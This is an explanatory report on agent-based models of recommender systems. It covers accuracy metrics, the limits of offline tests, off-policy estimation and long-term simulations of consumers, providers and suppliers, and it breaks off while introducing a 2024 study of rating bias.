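# Agent-Based Models of Recommender Systems: Effects over Time on Consumers, Providers and Suppliers

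## Recommender systems, accuracy measures and agent-based models

A recommender system is software that selects or ranks items for a person, usually from records of past behaviour. Streaming services use these systems to fill the home screen, shops to suggest a second purchase, and hotel-booking sites to order their listings. Research on them goes back to the mid-1990s. Jannach and Leitner note in *Agent-based Modeling in E-commerce* that most of this research has taken the perspective of the person receiving the recommendations and has tried to predict more accurately what that person will like.

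Researchers also study recommender systems with agent-based models, which are simulations where many agents follow their own rules and overall patterns arise from their interactions. In this field, most of the agents are simulated shoppers or viewers. Over hundreds of rounds, they receive recommendations, accept or ignore them, and send back ratings, while the researcher tracks sales, trust or variety. The simulation often contains an ordinary working recommender, so the way the recommender learns affects the results.

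### How a recommender learns

A recommender system works from a table with a row for each person and a column for each item. The entries can be explicit feedback, such as star ratings, or implicit feedback, such as a purchase, a click or a song played to the end. Most cells are empty, and the recommender has to estimate their values. *Recommender Systems*, a 2026 Boston University course lecture, uses the example of Amazon film reviews, in which 123,960 people wrote about 1.7 million reviews of 50,052 films, filling roughly 0.03% of the table.

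Collaborative filtering does this from past behaviour alone, with no description of the items. The developers of Tapestry, the first recommender system, coined the term, according to Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*. Take three people and four films, with ratings from 1 to 5 stars:

| | War film | Action comedy | Farce | Heist film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
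| Ana | 4 | 3 | 2 | ? |
| Ben | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Chloe | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Ana's ratings rise and fall with Ben's (a correlation of +1) and move in the opposite direction to Chloe's (−1). A simple neighbour method therefore leaves out Chloe's ratings and predicts that Ana will give the heist film 4 stars, the same as Ben's rating. Real systems average the ratings of many neighbours and correct for harsh raters and for films that everyone rates highly.

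Matrix factorisation is a form of collaborative filtering that uses the whole table at once. It gives every person and every film a short list of numbers, called factors, and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Two factors are enough for this table. Read them, loosely, as action and humour:

- Ana (2, 1), Ben (2.5, 0.5), Chloe (0.5, 2.5)
- war film (2, 0), action comedy (1, 1), farce (0, 2), heist film (1.5, 0.5)

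Ben's predicted rating of the war film is 2.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, which matches his actual rating, and the predictions for the other ten known ratings are also correct. Ana's predicted rating of the heist film is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 3.5, half a star below the neighbour method's prediction, because this method also uses Chloe's ratings.

Nobody types the factors in. The computer searches for the values that make this quantity as small as possible:

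$$\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{known}} (r_{ui} - p_u \cdot q_i)^2 + \lambda\Big(\sum_u \lVert p_u\rVert^2 + \sum_i \lVert q_i\rVert^2\Big)$$

Here $r_{ui}$ is person $u$'s rating of item $i$, $p_u$ holds the person's factors and $q_i$ holds the item's. One common procedure fixes the item factors and solves for the person factors, then does the reverse, and repeats until the values converge. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises large factors, which discourages the model from memorising the ratings used to fit it. The labels "action" and "humour" are human interpretations of the factors. Koren and colleagues point out that some factors found in real data have no interpretation at all.

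### Scoring predictions and rankings

The standard way to judge a recommender without live customers is an offline test: hide part of a fixed dataset, train on the rest, and check how well the system predicts the hidden part. For predicted ratings the usual score is RMSE, short for root mean square error. Square each miss, average the squares over all the hidden ratings, and take the square root of that average:

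$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{e_1^2 + e_2^2 + \dots + e_m^2}{m}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of hidden ratings, and each $e$ is the gap between one prediction and the true rating. Suppose a system predicts 3.5, 2.5 and 4 for three hidden ratings that are actually 4, 2 and 2. It misses by 0.5, 0.5 and 2. The squares add up to 4.5, their mean is 1.5, and the RMSE is about 1.22 stars. This is higher than the average miss of 1 star because squaring gives the largest error more weight.

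A model's accuracy has to be measured on ratings hidden from it during training. A 20-factor model with a light penalty, fitted at Boston University to the most active part of the Amazon reviews, had an RMSE of 0.311 on the ratings used for training and 1.293 on the hidden ones. This was worse than predicting the same average rating for every film and every person, which gave 1.168. Using five factors and a heavier penalty reduced the RMSE on the hidden ratings to 1.006.

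The field's best-known contest also used RMSE to pick the winner. In 2006 Netflix, then an online DVD-rental company, released more than 100 million ratings and offered $1 million to the first team to achieve an RMSE 10 percent lower than its own system's. Reducing the RMSE from 0.9514 to the required 0.8563 took about three years.

People see a list, however, and rarely a predicted number of stars. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) measures how well that list is ordered. In its simplest version, each item the person would like adds 1 divided by $\log_2(\text{position}+1)$ to a total, which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. NDCG is this total divided by the highest total any ordering of the items could give, so it lies between 0 and 1. If a list of three films has two that a person likes, in first and third place, the total is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, the highest possible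 total is 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, and NDCG is 0.92. If those two films are in second and third place instead, NDCG falls to 0.69.

Another version gives more credit for items with higher ratings, and readers can't always tell which version was used. Tamm, Damdinov and Vasilev (2021), in *Quality Metrics in Recommender Systems*, fed identical predictions to ten software libraries. Seven returned an NDCG of 0.093. The others returned 0.08, 0.09 and 0.463, the last because a bug had left out the normalising step. *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric* (2023) proves that even correct normalising can change the order in which scores over many people rank the same recommenders.

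### Concentration and the feedback loop

RMSE and NDCG are averages over people or ratings. Neither describes how consumption spreads over the catalogue, and for that researchers borrow the Gini coefficient from the study of income inequality. *On the Impact of Graph Neural Networks in Recommender Systems* (2025) has a form that is easy to work by hand. Add up the differences between every pair of items, then divide by the number of items times the total:

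$$G = \frac{\sum_{i<j} |x_i - x_j|}{n \sum_i x_i}$$

If four films receive 10, 10, 10 and 70 views, three of the six pairs differ by 60 and the other three by 0, so $G$ = 180 / (4 × 100) = 0.45. Equal views give 0. If one film took all 100 views, $G$ would be 0.75, because the maximum for $n$ items is $(n-1)/n$, which approaches 1 as the catalogue grows. Papers differ in what they count as $x$. Some use views or purchases, while the formula in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) uses exposure, meaning appearances on recommendation lists. These choices can give different results, since a recommender could spread exposure evenly while people kept clicking the same few items.

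Concentration can build up by itself through a feedback loop in which recommendations influence what people choose, and those choices become the next training data. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a coevolution of individuals and algorithms. In a toy example, two films please people equally, but one has 11 views and the other 10, and the recommender shows everybody the one with more views. Each week 100 people watch one film each. Half take the recommendation and half choose between the two at random, so the first film gains 75 views a week and the second 25. After ten weeks the films have 761 and 260 views, and the Gini coefficient has risen from 0.02 to 0.25, though nobody's taste has changed. A recommender trained on those records would treat the first film as nearly three times as attractive, and an offline test on the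 same records would give it a better score for doing so.

The proportion of consumers who follow the recommendation, one half in this example, is the adoption rate. In a simulation, it is the probability that a consumer chooses from the recommended list instead of independently. Barlacchi and colleagues make this rate an adjustable parameter and retrain the recommender at regular intervals, so that they can vary the strength of the feedback loop while holding everything else fixed.

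### Consumers, providers and suppliers

Jannach and Zanker (2022), in *Value and Impact of Recommender Systems*, distinguish three parties with a stake in a recommender system: consumers, who receive the recommendations; the provider, the business that runs the system and earns from it; and suppliers, whose items it recommends. For news and social media sites with enormous reach, they add society at large. On a hotel-booking site, the consumer wants a suitable room, while the provider would like to promote the hotels that pay the highest commission. The supplier, a hotel chain or the owner of a single property, wants to appear on the list as often as possible, and a chain may care most about a hotel that is half empty that month.

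These goals overlap, since a booking that pleases the guest can serve all three parties, but they also conflict. A provider that neglects consumers' interests risks lower revenue in the short term and lost credibility in the long term. Suppliers may also become dissatisfied if their interests are neglected.

In this report, the provider runs the recommender and the supplier offers the items, but papers use the word "provider" in different ways. Jannach and Zanker use it for the platform. *RecSim NG* (Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) uses it for content creators and vendors, which this report calls suppliers. *Understanding Longitudinal Dynamics of Recommender Systems with Agent-Based Modeling and Simulation* (Adomavicius, Jannach and colleagues, 2021) uses it for both, referring to "providers of recommendation services" and, within a few paragraphs, to "content providers".

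### What an agent-based model contains

Adomavicius and colleagues break an agent-based model into agents, an environment and interactions. The agents differ from one another and make their own decisions. Each consumer agent might have its own tastes, rule for picking items and level of trust in the provider. The provider and the recommender engine can also be agents. The environment depends on the research question and might be a social setting, a physical space or the technical system that delivers the recommendations. Interactions may be direct, as when a consumer sends the provider a rating, or indirect, as when many consumers' posts form a public opinion that others then read. The researcher also has to specify who can affect whom, and in what order.

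In an agent-based model, the modeller writes rules for individual agents and studies what happens to the whole system. Sales may concentrate on a few films, or trust may collapse, because of how the agents interact, without the code having to specify either outcome.

The general simulation loop that Adomavicius and colleagues describe runs as follows:

1. Initialise: create the consumers, the catalogue of items and a starting database of ratings.
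2. Recommend: the engine prepares a list for each consumer.
3. Choose: some of the consumers consume an item, with a probability and a choice model (the rule for picking an item, or none) that the researcher has set.
4. Rate: each of them forms an opinion of the item and, with a further probability, submits it as a rating.
5. Retrain: the engine adds the new ratings to its database and updates its predictions, while consumers and items enter or leave according to their lifespans.
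6. Log: the program records prediction error and any other measure of interest, then returns to step 2.

On Ana's next evening, the heist film might top her list with a predicted rating of 3.5. She watches it, her built-in tastes yield a 2, and she submits that rating. This fills the blank cell, and the engine refits, changing both her factors and the film's. Because the engine also uses the film's factors to predict Ben's and Chloe's ratings, those predictions change too, and the three users affect one another's lists without ever having met.

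Step 4 requires Ana's true opinion of every film, including the ones she never watches, which no ordinary dataset contains. The researcher has written the rule that produces these opinions, and can therefore compare the recommender's predictions with them. This is very convenient, but the obvious objection to the method is that these "true" opinions are assumptions.

### Simulations built to train algorithms

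Some simulators are built much like agent-based models but are used to train reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error which sequence of actions earns the most reward. Training in a simulator avoids giving real customers poor recommendations while the algorithm learns. *RecSim* (Ie, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) presents a Google platform for this purpose. It has simulated users with hidden interests, simulated items, a choice model, and a rule that updates a user's interests or satisfaction after each choice. *RecoGym* (Rohde, Bonner and colleagues, 2018) presents a comparable environment for product recommendations in online advertising.

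In *RecSim*, the blog post that announced the platform, Mladenov and Hsu (2019) wrote that high-fidelity simulation of all user behaviour was not an explicit goal; they wanted a controlled setting for developing, evaluating and comparing algorithms. In *Balancing Consumer and Business Value of Recommender Systems*, Ghanem, Leitner and Jannach (2022) distinguish such frameworks, which measure the performance of a machine-learning method, from their own agent-based model, which is meant to capture the behaviour of varied, independent agents.

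Jannach and Leitner go further and say that the reinforcement-learning simulations are not agent-based. That may be true of RecoGym, but it is hard to reconcile with RecSim NG, RecSim's successor, which Mladenov and colleagues designed to accommodate content creators and vendors with their own incentives. The two approaches differ mainly in the question researchers use them to answer. RecSim users typically want to know which algorithm performs best over a long series of interactions, whereas agent-based modellers more often fix the provider's recommendation strategy (its rule for ranking items) and study what happens to everyone else.

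Adomavicius and colleagues give the example of a shop that starts recommending the items with the highest profit margins. Because recommendations persuade, sales of those items rise at first. After enough disappointing purchases, consumers stop trusting the recommender, or the shop. Measuring sales only in the first week would make the change look successful. Companies can guard against this mistake by running long live experiments, but academic researchers seldom have access to a working platform, so they use simulations instead. Whether simulation is a good substitute depends on what following several parties over time reveals that a single accuracy score does not.

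## What offline accuracy tests show and miss

More than 70% of published studies on recommender systems relied on offline tests, according to a count cited in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026). The share can be higher in narrower fields. One such field is calibrated recommendation, which tries to match the mix of genres on a person's recommendation list to the mix in their history. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025) found that 88% of studies in that field were offline, 8% were user studies, and only one paper ran a live experiment.

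### How an offline test works

The details vary, but a typical test of several competing recommenders runs as follows:

1. Choose a log of past behaviour. Each entry records a person, an item and an action such as a rating, click or purchase, usually with the time.
2. Clean the log. Researchers commonly drop people and items with only a few entries, for example fewer than five.
3. Split the entries into training, validation and test parts, often 80%, 10% and 10%.
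4. Fit each recommender to the training part, and use the validation part to choose settings such as the number of factors.
5. Have each recommender rank items for every person, either from the whole catalogue or from a sample of perhaps 1,000 items.
6. Compare the rankings with the hidden choices in the test part, using a measure such as NDCG, and average the scores over people.

Offline tests are easy to run because the researcher needs neither volunteers nor a working platform. Anyone with the same data and the same split can repeat the test and compare a new method with an old one under identical conditions. The tests also use choices that real people made, such as buying a book or watching a film, rather than those of simulated consumers. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* describes a sensible use for such tests, which is to eliminate weak models before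 anyone tries the rest on users.

It is less certain how well offline tests identify the weak models. The few items that people rate are not a random sample of the catalogue. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) checked ordinary offline rankings of models against two unusually complete sets of feedback. In the first, 51 users of the film site MovieLens rated their interest in watching each of a large pool of recommended films. The second records how much 1,411 users of the Chinese video app Kuaishou watched of nearly every one of 3,327 videos.

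The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is +1 if two rankings order every pair of models the same way and −1 if they order every pair oppositely. On MovieLens, the best offline design reached 0.43, so it ordered about 71% of pairs correctly. The model that came first on the fuller judgements ranked no higher than 23rd under any offline design. On the Kuaishou data, τ was negative under every design, so models that did well offline tended to do badly on the fuller data. Parajuli and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but they suggest it may be partly due to treating the share of a video watched as a rating and partly due to splitting the data without regard to time. The result weakens the case for trusting small differences between models on a single dataset, though it is not a reason to reject offline tests in general.

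### Three gaps in an accuracy score

McNee, Riedl and Konstan (2006) argued in *Being accurate is not enough* that the field's narrow focus on accuracy had been misguided and even detrimental, because the most accurate recommendations are sometimes not the most useful. Someone who has watched two films of a trilogy will probably watch the third, so recommending it would score well but help very little. In a 2012 workshop preface, Amatriain, Castells and colleagues described a "general consensus" that measuring error on hidden ratings was far from enough, although it was still the dominant offline measure. Ranking measures such as NDCG address part of that criticism.

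McNee and colleagues wanted evaluation to centre on the user. But even a good measure of usefulness to the user would be incomplete if researchers computed it only once, on old data.

The data in an offline test do not change in response to the recommender being tested. Ana built up her film history while an older system was choosing her lists. If a new recommender puts an unfamiliar film at the top, the log can't show what she would have done, and the test counts a miss even if she would have loved it. The test also counts it as a success when the recommender predicts a purchase she would have made without any recommendation. *Price and Profit Awareness in Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Adomavicius, 2017) describes an argument by the marketing scholar Bodapati that firms should consider what a customer would do with no recommendation before deciding what to recommend.

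Accuracy metrics also measure only how well a system predicts consumers' preferences. RMSE and NDCG don't account for how much commission a recommended hotel pays, or whether one chain fills every list or fifty small hotels share them.

An offline accuracy test also misses effects that build up over time, such as people losing trust in the system or suppliers giving up and leaving. It scores each hidden choice separately, so a tenth bad recommendation in a row counts no more than the first. Parajuli and colleagues accept that better data would not solve this problem, because even a perfect offline test might miss feedback loops and long-term satisfaction.

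### Profit and relevance in a single round

Researchers can include the provider's interests in an offline test fairly easily. Jannach and Adomavicius used MovieLens 1M, a public dataset of about a million film ratings. They gave each film a random profit between $0 and $4, averaging $2, and used matrix factorisation to predict ratings. They then moved more profitable films up the list if their predicted rating was above a chosen threshold, rather than simply recommending the ten films with the highest predictions. Lowering the threshold gives the provider a wider choice of profitable films but makes the recommendations somewhat less relevant.

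They first assumed that every user buys one film from the list. With a threshold of about 4.5 stars, average profit rose from about $2 to $3, with minimal loss of accuracy. A threshold of 4 raised profit by over 80% and reduced accuracy by less than 10%. Given these results, a business would be tempted to lower the threshold further.

They then dropped the guaranteed sale and let the probability of a purchase fall exponentially as the predicted rating fell. Profit was then highest at a threshold of 4.5. Below that, the extra profit per sale no longer made up for the lost sales. Ordinary recommendations, which ignored profit, earned $1.30 per user, less than any profit-aware setting they plotted.

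The second version is more realistic because users can refuse, but they still have no memory, so a user's probability of buying depends on today's list and not on whether earlier purchases were disappointing. The profits are also invented, and they are unrelated to quality, which may not be true in a real shop. Jannach and Adomavicius called their assumptions "highly stylized" and wrote that the long-term perspective had been "largely underexplored". They found one earlier mathematical model, by Hosanagar and colleagues in 2008, in which the best balance between margin and relevance depended on the recommender's reputation. A recommender with a poor reputation did better to give up profit until it had restored its reputation.

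### A worked example with declining trust

An invented example shows how much memory can matter. A shop is choosing between two recommendation strategies. The margin-first strategy earns 3 per sale. Customers buy with probability 0.5 in the first period, but this probability falls by 3% each period as they lose trust. The relevance-first strategy earns 2 per sale, and its purchase probability stays at 0.5.

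Relevance-first therefore earns an expected 2 × 0.5 = 1 per customer in every period. Margin-first earns

$$3 \times 0.5 \times 0.97^{\,t-1} = 1.5 \times 0.97^{\,t-1}$$

in period $t$, and its total after $n$ periods is $50\,(1 - 0.97^{\,n})$.

| Period | Margin-first, this period | Relevance-first, this period | Margin-first, total | Relevance-first, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
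| 4 | 1.37 | 1.00 | 5.74 | 4.00 |
| 14 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 17.36 | 14.00 |
| 15 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 18.34 | 15.00 |
| 29 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 29.33 | 29.00 |
| 30 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 29.95 | 30.00 |
| 52 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 39.74 | 52.00 |

Margin-first loses its per-period lead in the 15th period, but its total does not fall behind until the 30th. A manager who compares totals after a four-period trial will see margin-first 43% ahead and choose it. If a period is a week, that choice costs the shop nearly a quarter of its profit over the year. The fall in the purchase rate from 50% to about 46% by the fourth period is a warning, but to act on it the manager would have to notice the trend and assume that it will continue.

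Margin-first can be the better choice under different assumptions. If the purchase probability falls by 1% per period instead of 3%, margin-first keeps its per-period lead until the 42nd period and its cumulative lead until the 89th. Over 52 periods it earns 61.06, compared with 52 for the other strategy, so choosing by the short trial would be right. A seasonal shop that closes after 20 periods should choose margin-first even if the probability falls by 3% per period, because it earns 22.81 instead of 20. Margin-first also stays ahead if the decline stops early enough. The two strategies earn the same per period when margin-first customers buy with probability one third, so if trust levels off at a purchase probability of 0.4, margin-first earns 1.2 per period from then on and never falls behind.

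The decision therefore depends on how fast trust falls, which an accuracy score doesn't measure. Evidence from real customers is mixed. Jannach and Adomavicius cite one study in which irrelevant or biased recommendations damaged trust, and an email experiment in which profit-maximising recommendations did not immediately reduce it. Agent-based models of trust and profit replace the fixed 3% with a rule for how each customer's experiences change their trust, although the modeller still has to choose the rule.

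### Better measures and stricter splits

Many researchers now report diversity and fairness alongside accuracy, using measures such as the Gini coefficient of exposure. These measures partly make up for scoring only the consumer's side, because they show whether a few suppliers take most of the places on the lists. This helps when comparing two recommenders that are equally accurate but favour different items. But these measures still use lists from a single round on old data, so they can't show whether a musician who gets no exposure for six months would stop releasing songs.

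Offline tests can also train a recommender on data from after the choice it has to predict. A popular method, leave-one-out, splits the data by hiding each person's last choice and training on everything else. Suppose Ana watched her last film in 2019 and Ben watched his in 2021. The recommender then predicts Ana's 2019 choice using what Ben watched in 2020, which no real system could have done. In *Time to Split*, Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues (2025) found that 77.3% of 75 recent papers on recommenders that predict a person's next choice used this kind of split. Using a single cut-off date for everyone prevents the leak. They also show that the choice of split can change which model ranks first.

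Mancino and colleagues examined 517 papers published between 2001 and 2024 and recorded how each paper split each dataset. Of the 1,497 cases they recorded, 57% used random splits and about 27% used explicitly time-ordered splits, which had slowly become more common since about 2016. Random splits can suit some questions, such as filling in a static table of ratings, but they are a poor guide to how well a recommender would predict future behaviour.

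A strict cut-off date makes an offline test fairer, but it closes none of the three gaps. The people in the test period were still responding to the old recommender, and the new one has no effect on what they do next. A strict cut-off also doesn't guarantee that the test is demanding. *An Embarrassingly Simple Graph Heuristic Reveals Shortcut-Solvable Benchmarks for Sequential Recommendation* (2026) used such a cut-off on six datasets, and on five of them a simple heuristic's top ten included more of the hidden choices than the more elaborate models' did.

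### Estimating untried strategies from logged data

Off-policy estimation tackles the unreactive data directly. It uses data collected under one strategy to estimate how well another would have done. Its literature calls a strategy a policy: a rule that gives the probability of showing item $a$ to a person in situation $x$. If the old policy $\pi_0$ produced the log and the new policy is $\pi_1$, the basic estimate, known as inverse propensity scoring, is

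$$\hat V(\pi_1) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_1(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the reward after recommendation $i$, such as 1 for a play and 0 otherwise. The fraction gives more weight to recommendations that the new policy would make more often than the old one did.

Suppose a streaming service features a thriller on a random 80% of visits and a documentary on the rest. In 1,000 visits, the thriller gets 80 plays from 800 appearances and the documentary gets 40 from 200. To estimate how many plays the service would get if it always featured the documentary, an analyst gives each documentary play a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and each thriller play a weight of 0. The estimate is 40 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.2 plays per visit, twice the thriller's rate, although the service has never tried that policy.

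The method needs the old policy to have shown the alternatives often enough. If the service had shown the documentary on only 1% of visits, it might have had 2 plays from 10 appearances. Each play would then have a weight of 100, and one more play would raise the estimate from 0.2 to 0.3. With no appearances, there would be no basis for an estimate. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) notes that large platforms often don't randomise, because randomising over so many possible items is inefficient and risky, and proposes using the randomness in people's clicks instead.

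Netflix randomises a small fraction of its traffic. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (Kong, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company uses off-policy estimates to compare models that choose which artwork or video preview to show for each title. For previews, the estimates ranked three models in the same order as a five-week live test. For artwork, two partial improvements raised the estimates by 1.1% and 2.2% for one shape of image. When Netflix tested them on members, neither significantly changed the overall measure alone, but the two combined did. This fits the practice described in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026), where off-policy estimates are used for preliminary screening and the decision is often based on live tests.

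Off-policy estimation can make up for the data's failure to react to one recommendation at a time, provided that the log contains enough variety. If the reward is profit, it can also cover the provider's side. Effects that accumulate over many recommendations are much harder to estimate. Suppose the shop in the worked example tossed a coin for each customer in each period to decide which strategy to use. One customer in 16 would receive margin-first recommendations for the first four periods. Only one in $2^{30}$, or about one in a billion, would receive them for the first 30, so the log would almost certainly contain nobody who had experienced the long-run effect.

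### Long A/B tests

A company can instead run an A/B test, which assigns each customer to one strategy and keeps them on it. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) calls A/B tests the "gold standard" for comparing decision systems. A long enough test captures how customers react to what they actually see and how the effects accumulate, both of which offline tests miss. The company can close part of the remaining gap by recording profit as well as satisfaction.

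Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, point out that a year-long test delays every decision that depends on it and may give some users a much worse service for the whole year. Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, also raise privacy concerns and propose testing on simulated users instead. The Netflix artwork and preview tests were shorter, at about four or five weeks, but in the worked example a test of that length would lead to the wrong choice of strategy.

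Companies can try to predict the long-term result from a short test. They usually use past data to estimate how early signals, such as clicks and likes, relate to later activity, then apply that relationship to the new strategy. This works only if the early signals capture everything about the strategy that affects the later outcome, an assumption called surrogacy. The worked example violates this assumption. Both strategies sell to half of their customers in the first period, so early purchases alone would predict the same future for both.

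Saito and colleagues relax the assumption by splitting the long-term outcome into a part that early signals predict and a part that depends on the recommended item itself. They tested this on data from about four million users of a music streaming service, using signals from the first week to estimate how much people would stream in the third. The next-best method had a squared error 9% to 15% higher than theirs. That is a real improvement, but three weeks is short for a long-term outcome, and Saito and colleagues want tests over longer periods.

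Even a longer A/B test can miss a recommender's effects on suppliers if it divides only consumers, because both groups share the same catalogue. If a musician loses most of her listeners in one group, she may keep recording because of her income from the other. If she does quit, both groups lose the songs she would have recorded, so comparing the groups won't reveal the loss.

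## Simulations of consumers who rely on recommendations

Each recommendation that a consumer follows also becomes training data, so heavy use of a recommender could make its later recommendations worse. This is hard to check on real platforms because, as Adomavicius and colleagues point out, people choose how to use recommendations, and those who follow them closely may differ in other ways from those who don't. A simulation avoids this problem because the researcher sets the adoption rate.

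### The performance paradox

*Understanding longitudinal dynamics of recommender systems performance* (Adomavicius, Gupta and colleagues, 2013) presented an early agent-based model of the problem. The same four researchers later published a fuller study, *Consumption and Performance* (Zhang, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2020), which compares many kinds of consumers and several ways of choosing.

The model repeats the loop described earlier: the system recommends items, consumers choose among them and may rate them, and the system retrains. It uses collaborative filtering to make the recommendations. Consumers differ in their tastes, how long they stay active, how often they consume, how they choose items and how likely they are to submit a rating. Items differ in their content, release date and lifespan. The model uses these characteristics to generate each consumer's true preference for any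 item.

Zhang and colleagues varied how heavily consumers relied on recommendations and whether those recommendations were personalised, based on overall popularity, or a combination of the two. They tracked the accuracy of the engine's predictions, the diversity of consumption across the catalogue, and the relevance of consumption (how well the items people consumed suited their tastes).

Relying on the recommender generally made it less useful in the long run, which Zhang and colleagues call the performance paradox.

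Later summaries disagree about what happened to accuracy. Adomavicius and colleagues, two of whom worked on the 2020 study, wrote in 2021 that with excessive reliance the system's quality, for example its accuracy and diversity, "will diminish over time". Jannach and Leitner say that recommendations in the 2013 model become increasingly inaccurate and homogeneous, and that the 2020 study examines the same phenomenon more closely. But Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026), in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, report that heavier reliance raised relevance, lowered diversity and led to "diminishing accuracy improvements".

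The 2020 study's summary for practitioners supports the milder version. *Consumption and Performance* reports there that reliance hurts diversity and slows the system's "learning pace", defined as the rate at which predictive accuracy improves. Accuracy therefore kept improving, but more slowly than it would have with less reliance. The stronger wording may come from the 2013 model, which the 2021 summary covers in the same sentence. The practitioner summary is a little more cautious about relevance than Holzleitner and colleagues are. It states that reliance helps people find relevant items, but it attributes improvements in relevance over time to certain mixed strategies.

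Slower improvement is harder to detect than falling accuracy. Suppose two copies of a film service start with an RMSE of 1.10 stars. After a year, the RMSE has fallen to 0.90 in the copy whose customers mostly choose for themselves, and to 1.00 in the copy whose customers follow the recommendations. The second copy's managers would see a year of steady progress. They would need the first copy's figures to know that they had lost half of the possible improvement.

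### Why steered choices are less informative

The earlier matrix factorisation example shows how a recommender can learn very little from additional ratings. Dan is a new customer who likes action and humour equally, with true factors (2, 2). He watches the war film, whose factors are (2, 0), and rates it 4. The recommender then suggests similar films, and he rates one with factors (1.5, 0) a 3. Both ratings fit a first factor of 2, but they give no information about the second because neither film has any humour. The penalty on large factors therefore pushes Dan's second factor to zero. His predicted rating for the farce, with factors (0, 2), is about 0, so it goes to the bottom of his list.

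Dan would actually give the farce a 4. Rating the farce once would correct the mistake, but rating ten more pure action films would not.

Overestimates are easier to fix. If the recommender overestimates how much Dan will like a film, the film goes to the top of his list, he watches it, and his low rating exposes the error. An underestimated film stays near the bottom, where he is unlikely to find it and rate it. Statisticians call ratings that are absent for this kind of reason "missing not at random". *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) notes that ratings are skewed towards liked items even without a recommender, since people try to avoid things they expect to dislike. Recommenders make the skew worse, and the article cites the 2020 simulation as evidence that this can harm their performance.

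*Do recommender systems benefit users?* (Yeung, 2015) takes the same mechanism to an extreme in a much simpler model. It simulates 2,000 users and 100 products, and assigns one taste to each user and each product. Each user owns a fixed number of products, such as seven. At each step, a randomly chosen user either picks a product that matches their taste or takes the top recommendation, then discards an old product at random. The recommender uses only data on which products each user owns, and it suggests products that are often owned together with those the user already has.

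When users made too few deliberate choices, the recommender did no better than random recommendations, which with ten tastes would match the user's taste 10% of the time. Above a threshold share of deliberate choices, its accuracy jumped to 100% under one common measure of product similarity and rose more gradually under another. In one version with ten tastes, the threshold was about 73%, so recommendations were fully accurate only if the adoption rate was below about 27%.

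In Yeung's model, heavy reliance on recommendations is enough to make a recommender useless, even if nobody manipulates it and users' tastes never change. The 73% threshold is not an estimate for any real shop. It rises when there are fewer tastes or when users own more products, and Yeung describes the perfect accuracy above it as an artefact of giving everyone a single taste. When users had two tastes, the recommender showed them too few products that matched the weaker one.

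Yeung's result is also bleaker than that of Zhang and colleagues, probably because Yeung's recommender gets no signal that a user is disappointed. When a user takes an unsuitable product, the recommender counts it as a sign of interest, whereas a disappointed consumer in the framework of Zhang and colleagues can submit a low rating.

Yeung then gave the recommender an ordinary offline test by hiding some of the purchases. The score was the probability that the recommender ranked a correct product above an arbitrary one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. When users made few deliberate choices, the real score, based on their tastes, was about 0.5, but the score on hidden purchases was much higher because users had bought what the recommender suggested. Yeung also started from MovieLens data on 944 users and 1,683 films, treating films that a user had rated 3 or above as the ones the user truly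 liked. The same thing happened, and the score on hidden purchases was highest where the real score was lowest.

### Mixing personalised and popular choices

Zhang and colleagues found that relevance could improve substantially over time when consumers used a certain combination of personalised and popularity-based recommendations, but not when they relied on popularity alone.

A mixture of personalised and popularity-based recommendations could do better than either alone, as an invented example illustrates. A service has two films, one of which everybody would prefer. The weaker film came out earlier and has 60 views, while the better one has 40. Each week, 100 people choose a film. Personalised recommendations steer 80% of their followers to the better film. Popularity-based recommendations send everyone to the film with more views.

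If all 100 people follow popularity, the weaker film gets every view forever. If they all follow personalised recommendations, 80 a week watch the better film and the other 20 watch the weaker one because of prediction errors. If 70 follow personalised recommendations and 30 follow popularity, the better film gains 56 views a week and the weaker one 44 for the first two weeks, which puts the better film ahead by 152 total views to 148. From then on, the 30 people who follow popularity also watch the better film, and its weekly audience rises to 86.

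In this example, personalised choices make the view counts informative about quality, and popularity then helps some of the people whose personal predictions are wrong. This result depends on the proportions. With an even split, the better film would gain only 40 views a week to the weaker film's 60 and would never catch up. The example also assumes that one film is better for everyone. For a person with unusual tastes, the most popular film could easily be a worse choice than the personalised one.

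The 2020 study suggests that designers examine past recommendations and choices to infer how their users choose, then adjust the system to suit its long-term goals. To do this, they need records of both what the system recommended and what people consumed.

### Ratings pulled towards the displayed prediction

So far, the simulated consumers have rated items honestly. In *Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems’ Performance*, Zhou, Zhang and Adomavicius (2024) used the same kind of simulation to study what happens over time when a prediction shown before consumption distorts the rating given afterwards. They varied the size of this distortion, which can arise in normal use, without any intention to mislead, because every recommender makes some prediction errors.

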